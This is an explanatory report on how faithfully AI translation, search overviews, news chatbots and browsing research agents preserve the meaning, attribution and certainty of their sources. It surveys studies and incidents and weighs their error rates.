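Hindi speakers choose pronouns and verb forms to show respect. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) found respectful forms in 56 percent of GPT-4o's Hindi translations, compared with 87 percent in Hindi Wikipedia. When writing from scratch in Bengali, most models were often more deferential than Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figures show how people write, which may differ from how human translators would handle the texts GPT-4o translated.

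Writers of Japanese often leave out the subject of a sentence. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating into English often supply the wrong one, so that "he" becomes "she" or the translation swaps the person who acted and the person affected. Systems translating into Japanese often choose the wrong level of formality.

Idioms are often mistranslated too. The Chinese phrase "draw a snake and add feet" means to spoil something by overdoing it, and a literal translation is fluent but baffling. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had people check 900 translations, by nine systems, of idioms from news, Wikipedia, social media and other web pages. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28 percent of its translations. Automatic quality scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the human ratings (below 0.48), so developers who rely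 on those scores could easily miss these errors.

Newer models still struggle with less common languages. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), three native speakers rated translations of Moroccan Arabic expressions. They gave Atlas-Chat 27B, an open model built for that dialect, an average of 3.3 out of 5 and ranked it above Claude Sonnet 4.6. An LLM judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher.

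### A death that didn't happen

In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation, quoted by NDTV, began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". It also split the actress's name between two fragments, one ending "senior actress B." and the other beginning "Took darshan of Saroja Devi's earthly body" (*darshan* is a reverent viewing).

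In Kannada, a description such as "who passed away yesterday" comes before the noun it describes, so it probably stood between the minister's name and the actress's. The system apparently attached the verb to the minister instead of the actress. It also seems to have read the full stop after the initial "B." as the end of a sentence. The garbled second half might have alerted a careful reader to the error, but the false report of the minister's death was in the first six words.

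Siddaramaiah called such errors "especially dangerous when it comes to official communication", according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). His government asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it became more accurate. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the fault.

One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but at the scale of machine translation, even a low rate would produce many errors. *Automated Misinformation* cites a Facebook announcement that one of the company's models would support 25 billion translations a day. If one in a million went this badly wrong, there would be 25,000 such errors a day.

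### A hundred rounds of translation

In a chain experiment, each output becomes the next input, as in the game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) started with 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words, divided equally among book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. A model translated each text into another language and back into English, then did the same with the result, for 100 round trips in all. After each round trip, an LLM judge split the new version into individual claims and checked them against the original.

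The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small. The table shows how steeply the share of supported claims fell for the news articles.

| Language between the English versions | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These figures are useful only for comparing languages. They can't all be average losses per round over 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 can fall by at most 0.01 per round on average. The damage was smallest with French and largest with Thai. Mohamed and colleagues point to each language's similarity to English and how much of it was in the models' training data. The alphabet can't be the whole explanation, since Vietnamese uses Latin letters and still did worse than Chinese with Mistral.

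One news item went through Thai with Llama as follows, in condensed form.

| Round | The story |
|---|---|
| 0 | A driver receives a fine after slabs fall off his lorry and wreck a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 2 | The driver receives a fine after one slab falls and damages a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus receives a fine of $50,000 after a rock falls off it and cars swerve off the road. |
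| 50 | The bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion. |
| 100 | A small car receives the $50,000 after colliding with the rock. |

The number 50,000 stays the same throughout, but its meaning changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. The vehicle at fault becomes the victim. Checking only whether the numbers are right would reveal few errors.

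Fewer claims kept their support when the text passed through more languages. When each round went through both French and Thai, alternating at random between Llama and Mistral, only 6.3 percent of claims still had support after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German reduced this to 5.4 percent. Both chains were at 4 percent after 100 rounds, and the decline had levelled off because so few supported claims remained.

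Temperature made a large difference in a smaller test with 30 articles and French. Close to temperature 0, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A model at temperature 0 should always give the same output for the same input, so once a round trip returns the text unchanged, every later round should too. The result is compatible with Belem and colleagues' finding that temperature 0 distorts certainty more, because a text can lose a "may" in the first round and then stay the same.

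The model also preserved more of the source text when it was told not to add, omit or modify any detail than when it was simply asked for a translation.

### Where repeated rewriting settles

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps in English. Six models each received 20 human-written texts and one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers tracked how toxic (rude or disrespectful), positive, difficult and long the texts were, and asked whether different starting texts ended up alike. They call such an end point an attractor.

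To find it, they fitted a straight line,

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

Suppose difficulty is measured in years of schooling, and that *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2. A text that starts at 20 years ends the chain at 12, and one that starts at 5 ends at 9. Another 50 steps would bring them to 10.4 and 9.8. Both are approaching *I*/(1 − *s*), which is 10. The strength of the attraction is 1 − *s*, here 0.8, and a strength of 0 would mean no attraction.

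Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost nothing in every task. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased texts, but changed more when they took inspiration from texts or continued them. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. Overall, attraction was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing. In a test with Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened attraction for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing.

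None of the four measures tracks meaning. A text could keep its tone and length through 50 steps while every fact in it changed, so the stability of rephrasing is only weak evidence that meaning is preserved.

Repeated rewriting can also settle into a cycle between similar wordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times and found that each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier. One original text said that the US Senate filibuster prevents 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round the filibuster was a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority", in the eighth a "protection" against "overpowering the minority", and in the ninth a "safeguard" again. The wording had stopped drifting, but it never returned to "steamrolling". Translation back and forth produced a similar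 cycle, and switching between prompts or between models did not break it.

### Chains of people

Frederic Bartlett introduced this experimental design in *Remembering* (1932). British participants retold a Native American story to one another, and the story grew shorter and more conventional as unfamiliar details dropped out.

Models share some of these tendencies. Perez and colleagues cite an experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which chains of language models, like chains of people, favoured negative information, threats, social information and gender stereotypes. They also cite work that found that models, unlike people, have a strong bias toward factual information.

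But people in such experiments usually retell from memory, while a model has the whole text in front of it. If human chains lose more detail, that is mostly evidence about memory. A closer human parallel is the path from paper to press release to news story, where Sumner and colleagues found that most of the exaggeration was already in the press release. When AI repeatedly paraphrased scientific findings, most of the added certainty also appeared at the first step, while the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain with further rewriting.

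Drift seems to compound when each step adds new random errors, as at high temperature or in a language the model knows poorly, or when the source contains many hedges that can be dropped. It levels off when the model reaches wording that it reproduces, or when little of the original remains. A text that has stopped changing may therefore be either faithful to the source or badly distorted.

### Realistic chains

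Nobody seems to have counted how many texts pass through several AI systems, but the individual steps are common. A reporter may draft an article with AI, a reader abroad may see it in machine translation, and a chatbot may then summarise it. This chain has three steps, so the early rounds of these experiments are the most relevant.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports the best test of short chains with newer models. Models translated 200 English texts successively through four languages and back into English. An LLM judge deducted 1 point for a minor flaw, 5 for an error that altered the meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning, and a text needed at least 80 points to pass. If scores start at 100, a text with one complete loss of meaning fails, but a text with four errors that altered the meaning can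 still pass.

| Chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Three chains of widely used languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian | 97% | 89% |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5% | 60% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40% | 4% |

For major languages, a good model can translate a text five times and usually keep it usable, far better than the small models did in Mohamed and colleagues' chains. Slang and other informal language was the hardest category, where Gemini's pass rate was 80 percent and the average across all models was 31 percent. In a separate set of deliberately difficult sentences, Gemini's pass rate was 66 percent on those with idioms and cultural metaphors.

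The test probably misses some of the changes described above, because every text starts and ends in English. "He came" can be translated into Turkish as *geldi* and back into English unchanged. A chain that started with *gelmiş* could also lose the indication that the speaker inferred the arrival or heard about it from someone else.

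## How faithful are AI search answers and news assistants to their sources?

The typical AI Overview cites eight pages, so checking one answer in full can mean reading all eight, whereas a translation has only one source text. Researchers have now checked large numbers of answers from products that people use. Two teams compared AI Overviews with the pages they link to, and a group of broadcasters had journalists grade chatbots' answers about the news. Their headline figures differ widely, from 9 to 58 percent, mostly because the groups counted different things.

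### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 Google searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They took the queries from Google's lists of trending searches in the US, so just over half were about sport. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of the searches (13.7 percent). The rate was 64.7 percent for queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest.

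A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into atomic claims. It compared each claim with the text of every page the Overview cited, then gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example from an AI Overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same fact |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | The date, the 2025 ceremony's end time and the usual length |
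| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without going into orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

The confusing label "omitted" means that a claim in the Overview is missing from the cited pages. Xu and colleagues did not look for facts or caveats that the Overviews left out.

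The last three labels add up to the study's main result, that 11.0 percent of claims were unsupported. Some borderline decisions are debatable. The researchers counted "vague" claims as supported, although the end time of the Oscars is only a reasonable guess from the cited pages. They counted the "ambiguous" claim about *Good Grief* as unsupported, but it may be fine, since a film can open in cinemas in one year and reach a streaming service in the next. The 2.7 percent of claims that a cited page contradicts are the clearest failures.

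The researchers could check 7,491 Overviews, which contained 10,816 unsupported claims, or an average of about 1.4 each. These claims were spread unevenly, and 41.9 percent of the Overviews had none. If each of an Overview's 13 or so claims independently had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, only about 22 percent of Overviews would have none (0.89<sup>13</sup>). Overviews with at least one unsupported claim had about 2.5 on average, and in 205 of them more than half the claims lacked support.

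Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". This is believable if it means that Overviews generally don't contradict their sources outright. But readers couldn't trace every statement to a cited page in more than half of the Overviews, so the claim is harder to accept if it means that they can.

The share of supported claims was highest for health (94.8 percent) and politics (93.7 percent), where mistakes can do the most harm, though the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews. Shopping had one of the lowest shares, at 85.9 percent after the researchers removed a query about live product availability.

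### What could move the 11 percent

Some of the claims counted as unsupported probably had support on pages that the researchers' software did not read. It did not read social media or video sites, which accounted for 14.2 percent of the cited links. Xu and colleagues calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent if these pages supported every "incorrect" or "omitted" claim in the Overviews that cited them.

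That is too generous even as a best case. If a news article contradicts a claim but a YouTube video supports it, the sources conflict, so under the researchers' rules the label would change from "incorrect" to "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Clearing only the "omitted" claims gives a rate of about 6.7 percent.

Pages that change by the hour caused another problem. An Overview may report the correct temperature, but the weather page will show a different one by the time a researcher's software reads it. The climate category was full of weather queries, and only 48 percent of its claims appeared to have support. Xu and colleagues regard this figure as an artefact of their method.

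Other limits could make the true rate higher. The checker compared each claim with all of an Overview's cited pages, so a claim could pass even if the page linked next to it didn't support it. Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, agreed with 98 and found the other two too lenient. One of those two was among the 20 "clear" verdicts in the sample. If the same 5 percent error rate held for all 82,933 "clear" claims, about 4,000 of them should have a less favourable label, though 20 verdicts are too few for a reliable estimate.

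The audit also provides little evidence about whether answers keep their sources' level of certainty. None of its five labels marks a claim as stronger than its source, so a claim that changes the page's "may cause" to "causes" might be labelled "vague" or even "clear". The model that split the text had instructions to skip speculative statements, such as "The company may benefit in the future", so many hedged sentences never reached the checker.

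### Are the cited pages any good?

An answer can match its sources and still be wrong if the sources are poor. Two teams have compared the sites that AI Overviews cite with those in Google's ordinary results, and reached opposite conclusions.

Xu and colleagues used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the other links on the first page of results. The other links did not score significantly higher in any category.

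In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results for 243 countries. They sorted sites by credibility using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. By this measure, AI search cited significantly fewer highly credible sources and significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did.

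Xu and colleagues suspect that these ratings are too coarse, but how a scale treats social media may matter more. Social and video platforms made up 41.4 percent of the first-page links in their data but only 14.2 percent of the links in AI Overviews. A scale that gives Facebook a low score will therefore pull down the average for ordinary results. A scale designed for news outlets may leave such platforms out and compare only the news sites. If so, AI Overviews could cite less social media but choose somewhat weaker news sites, and both findings would be correct.

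The studies also differ in their queries and dates. Aral and colleagues sampled real searches from nine collections, including questions about Covid and shopping, and their newest data are from 2025. Xu and colleagues studied trending topics in spring 2026. Neither team judged individual pages. Xu and colleagues had scores for only 60.5 percent of the links in AI Overviews and 51.8 percent of the ordinary links.

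The dispute matters less for faithfulness than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.05) between the credibility of the sources and the share of claims with support. Citing better sites would make the supported claims more trustworthy, but it probably wouldn't reduce the number of unsupported ones.

Readers also need to be shown the sources. Every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one citation. But in Aral and colleagues' data, only 50 percent of AI answers to Covid queries included references, compared with 92 percent for other queries.

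### More right answers, less support

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reported a test run at the *Times*'s request by Oumi, a startup whose products include a hallucination detector. Oumi entered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, into Google Search. AI Overviews answered 85 percent correctly in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91 percent in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

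Support from the cited pages moved in the opposite direction. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, compares the two versions on only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could collect usable answers and citations both times.

| AI Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
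| Right answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The newspaper wrote that 37 percent of *correct* answers lacked full support in October and 56 percent in February. These figures appear to come from the bottom row, which gives shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 percent, which is still an increase.

A 19-point change is too large to plausibly be sampling error, even with 158 questions, but its meaning is less clear. Links in AI Overviews often point to a particular passage, and Oumi's detector checked each claim against those passages, not the whole page. A claim supported only elsewhere on the page would therefore count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside the linked passages, so Gemini 3 may have become worse at choosing which passage to link to without making up more claims.

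On a larger set of 1,609 questions, tested only with Gemini 3, 39 percent of the Overviews were correct and fully supported, 52 percent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9 percent were wrong. An Overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, so it could get a date right and still add something false about the person.

Three of the newspaper's examples show different ways for an answer to go wrong:

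- Google gave 1987 as the year in which Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986. One cited page did not give a date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years.
- Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him, and stated that there was no record of his induction.
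- The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post in which he won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for the sport.

Only the answer about Yo-Yo Ma plainly contradicts its source. The hot-dog answer is faithful to a page that was entirely false.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". The errors matter little because, according to Webb, Gemini models score within about 3 points of their usual result on Google's own corrected version. The second objection is stronger because the questions were chosen to be hard.

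It also undermines the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That number comes from applying the error rate on hard questions to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, as if each produced an AI Overview. If only 13.7 percent did, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the same calculation would give about 7 million an hour. Aral and colleagues, using different queries, got AI answers for 67 percent of US searches in 2025. Nobody outside Google seems to know what share of all searches produce an AI Overview, or the error rate on ordinary searches.

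### Journalists grade the chatbots

For the study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent and some kind of problem in 81 percent. These figures exclude answers to extra questions on local topics, which bring the total to more than 3,000.

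| Type of significant problem | All answers | Differences between assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | Gemini 76%, Copilot 37%, ChatGPT 36%, Perplexity 30% |
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% | Gemini 72%, ChatGPT 24%, Copilot and Perplexity 15% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotes | 20% | All between 18% and 22% |
| Too little context for a non-expert | 14% | Copilot 23%, the others around 10% |
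| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Little difference |
| Opinion added and attributed to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used its content | Gemini 11% |

Gemini has a large effect on the overall rate, which would be about 34 percent without it. It accounts for more than half of the answers with significant sourcing problems, but the four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy.

The journalists' examples include most of the changes of meaning described in earlier sections. In one, ChatGPT reported that "of the 219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024, climate change intensified 25", which is about one in nine. Every number in that sentence appears in the source, but according to the source, 219 was the number of events scientists had recorded. They had enough information to study only 29 of them, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

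Other errors concerned attribution. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT as a critic of Viktor Orbán because SVT had reported other people's criticism. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". In a story about a strike in Birmingham, a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" was quoted as "drastic pay reductions", which would be acceptable as a paraphrase but is false as a quotation. Of the answers with direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotes.

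Some answers also obscured how certain their sources were. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35 percent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported that the agency had estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". The word "could" signals uncertainty, but a reader would hardly guess the probability of that range from it.

The assistants had the most trouble with questions about fast-moving or disputed topics. 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

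### How far to trust the 45 percent

The wording of the prompts probably raised the rate. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. Gemini often wrote "according to CBC News" without linking to anything from CBC. Journalists noted incorrect or uncheckable statements of this kind in 54 percent of Gemini's answers but in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that the instruction may be the cause.

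The test could also have made the assistants look better than usual, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks while collecting the answers. In everyday use, the assistants would have had less of the broadcasters' material to draw on.

The graders also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how AI companies used their employers' journalism while those employers wanted regulators to act against the companies. The examples are still real, and anyone can compare an altered quote with the original. But "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the rate varied from 26 to 67 percent between broadcasters. The EBU lists several possible reasons for this, including differences in how the graders applied the scale, language and the availability of sources.

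The journalists also didn't grade human-written news articles on the same topics under the same rules, so the study can't show whether an assistant's answer is worse than, say, a short article by a junior reporter.

Only the BBC's results allow a comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 in its first round, in December 2024, to 37 percent of 237 in its second.

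| Significant problem, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, though the change in accuracy could be. The BBC also tested paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round harder. But the broadcasters had to agree on the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking news, which made it easier.

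These results are well over a year old and come from models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures at a UN event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 45 percent figure is therefore best read as a measurement of assistants in mid-2025, and current ones may be better or worse.

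### A headline nobody wrote

AI can distort the news even when nobody has asked it a question. In 2024, Apple introduced an iPhone feature that condensed several notifications from one app into a single short text. That December, its summary of a group of BBC News alerts included a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The parts of the summary about Syria and South Korea were accurate.

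The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The case is extreme because readers who saw only the notification had no reason to doubt it. The notification had room for just a few words per story, with no surrounding text that might have exposed the mistake, and it showed the BBC's name beside a claim that came from Apple's software.

### Where chatbots do well

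AI systems can also correct a false premise in a user's question. In June 2026, Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, turned this false claim into a test question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" They put 30 such questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims.

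This is an advantage over a list of links. A search engine given a loaded question may return pages that share the question's premise, leaving the user to notice the problem, whereas a chatbot can reject the premise in its first sentence. But the test measures factuality, not faithfulness. A chatbot that faithfully summarised a Kremlin-aligned website would have failed, and one that ignored its sources could have passed by relying on sound background knowledge.

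Earlier NewsGuard research, cited in the EBU report, was much less encouraging. It found that chatbots' rate of false information on news topics nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. The two findings are compatible because the newer one compares chatbots with search engines, not with their own past performance. Chatbots may also have improved since the earlier research.

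*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive political questions. The recurring faults were subtler: some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and others presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such overgeneralisation can mislead people who need to know their rights.

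*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reviews three other audits and similarly reports that chatbots can get the facts right but handle context and judgement badly, and so give conspiracy theories some legitimacy. An answer can do this without stating anything false, for example by giving a debunked theory as much space as its refutation.

### Why the error rates don't match

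The main results look contradictory when set side by side.

| Study | Unit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | No support on any cited page, or a conflict | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overview | At least one such claim | 58.1% |
| Webb | Claim | No support in the linked passages | 33% |
| Webb | AI Overview | Wrong answer to the question | 9% |
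| Webb | AI Overview | Right answer, but at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| EBU | Chatbot answer | A problem that a journalist considered significant | 45% |

Suppose an answer makes 13 claims and gets the requested fact right, but one of the claims is a trivial detail that none of its sources mention. The error rate is 8 percent if each claim is scored separately, but the whole answer fails if it is scored as a unit. It would still pass Oumi's test of correctness, and a journalist might not find anything significant to report.

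Comparing two studies can mislead even when both report rates per claim. Webb's 33 percent is three times the 11 percent of Xu and colleagues, but the Overviews in Oumi's test were short, with about three claims each. They therefore averaged about one unsupported claim per Overview, fewer than the 1.4 that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi also accepted only the linked passages as evidence, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of every cited page they could read.

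The studies' questions differed as much as their scoring did. Trending sports queries, difficult trivia and disputed political stories aren't equally hard to answer, and the products changed between studies. An assistant with a 30 percent error rate on the broadcasters' questions therefore isn't necessarily worse than an AI Overview with an 11 percent error rate on baseball.

Comparisons within a study are much safer because the questions and graders stay the same. The broadcasters' results are good evidence that Gemini handled sources worse than Perplexity in mid-2025, at least when the assistants were told which sources to use. Oumi's results are reasonable evidence that AI Overviews became more accurate after the upgrade to Gemini 3, even though readers could confirm less of their content from the linked passages.

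## What changes when an AI agent browses and reports back?

A search answer usually comes from a single round of retrieval, while a browsing agent opens and reads web pages over many steps. Companies offer such agents as "deep research" tools that write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 142 statements and 18 sources per report from GPT-5's deep research mode, and few readers will check that many. The agent also writes much of its report from its own notes, so the source text goes through more rewrites than in a search answer.

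### From question to report

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of three open-source research agents. The two best known, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, share most of the steps below. The fifth step is what agents generally do when a task runs long.

1. Plan. A lead model, the orchestrator, or a separate planner splits the question into smaller ones. It may overlook a condition, such as "full-time" in a request for job openings.
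2. Search. The system sends queries to a search engine and gets back links and extracts. An extract can lack the sentence that qualifies it.
3. Read. A model condenses the pages. In MS-Agent it receives at most 50,000 characters of each, so it never sees a caveat near the end of a very long report.
4. Take notes. Another model combines several condensed pages into a note with citations. Here a number from one page can end up with a link to another.
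5. Compress. When the accumulated text nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, a model summarises it, and the summary replaces the original. Engineers call this compaction.
6. Write. The orchestrator turns the notes into a report and revises it.

Commercial products can work in much the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent, several search agents working in parallel, and an agent for citations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that "the essence of search is compression".

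Compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, is now the default in several widely used agent frameworks, according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026). The model doesn't receive the discarded material in later steps, and each summary becomes part of the input for the next one. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first. Summaries can also change the tone, and *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that restating notes in another voice can change which points seem settled.

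Here is an invented example of how a qualified claim might fare:

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | In a trial of 84 adults over 65, patients on the drug left hospital about a day earlier, but the difference may be due to chance. | |
| Note | Small trial, over-65s: drug may cut hospital stay by about a day. Could be chance. | Little of importance |
| Compressed note | Drug cuts hospital stay by about 1 day in over-65s. | The doubt and the size of the trial are gone. |
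| Report | The drug shortens hospital stays by a day, which lowers costs. | The age limit is gone, and a claim about costs has appeared. |

The report would probably link to the right page. The model that wrote it removed the age limit and added the costs, but it couldn't have restored the uncertainty, because that was no longer in its notes.

Hirsch and colleagues found chains like this in AI-Q. In one, a search tool summarised pages about a US Space Force office that coordinates work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. The summary added a commitment, found in none of the pages, to put tracking data into shared databases. A research note and then the final report repeated the commitment with links to real articles. In another chain, a model invented a procedure for Google's cloud service, including commands. The report condensed this into a vague sentence with a link to Google's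 real documentation, which made the invention harder to spot.

### Hedges in compressed notes

The most direct evidence on hedges comes from *Explicit, Not Longer*, a study by an independent researcher (Kwon, 2026). Kwon wrote 60 uncertain claims in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim, such as "(unconfirmed)", and one with the doubt in a labelled certainty field. Two Claude models compressed each claim and seven other notes to a total of 25 or 12 words. A model given only the compressed text then judged whether the claim was still there and still presented as uncertain.

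| Model | Doubt survived, in brackets | Doubt survived, in a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

These rates are low partly because compression often dropped the whole claim, which does less harm than keeping the claim but dropping the doubt. With the 25-word limit, Haiku kept about half the claims in either form. Of these, it stated 57 percent of the bracketed ones as plain fact, compared with 20 percent of the labelled ones. Lengthening the bracketed text did not help. Kwon compares the labelled field to grammatical evidentials, such as Turkish *-miş*.

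The loss matters because later steps respond to the wording. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a note about a user called Alice, who was not an administrator, and had them decide on requests for access. When the note said flatly that she was an administrator, every model granted 81 percent of the requests. When it said she was "probably" one, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24 and 40 percent. Naming a source for the flat claim made little difference to most models. Most also treated "reportedly" much like a plain fact, which is a concern for anyone who uses an agent to follow the news.

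In the same paper, two commercial memory products stored a passing remark about Alice's role as an unqualified fact. They corrected it when the conversation contained the correction, but not when her role had changed outside the conversation.

All of these notes were made for the tests, and nobody seems to have tracked hedges through a working research agent. Most studies of compaction measure whether an agent still completes its task. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that success rates fell, and varied more between runs, as compression became tighter.

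The user's conditions can disappear too. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced a test of whether side requests, which might include "use only trials since 2024", survive compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on average only 17 percent did.

### Which step makes the mistakes

To find the weak steps, Hirsch and colleagues ran the agents on 20 questions and sampled up to 200 sentences from each step. An LLM judge compared each sentence only with the material its step had received. Unsupported content and missing or incomplete citations counted as mistakes.

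| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% (several pages at once) | 0.9% (one page at a time) |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% |
| First draft | no separate step | 61.6% |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% |

Models condensed single pages well but made far more mistakes when they had to combine several. This matches the common experience that chatbots are safer for summarising one article than for reconciling ten. But the steps also used different models, so the difference may not be due to the task alone. AI-Q, for example, used a much smaller model to take research notes than to write the report.

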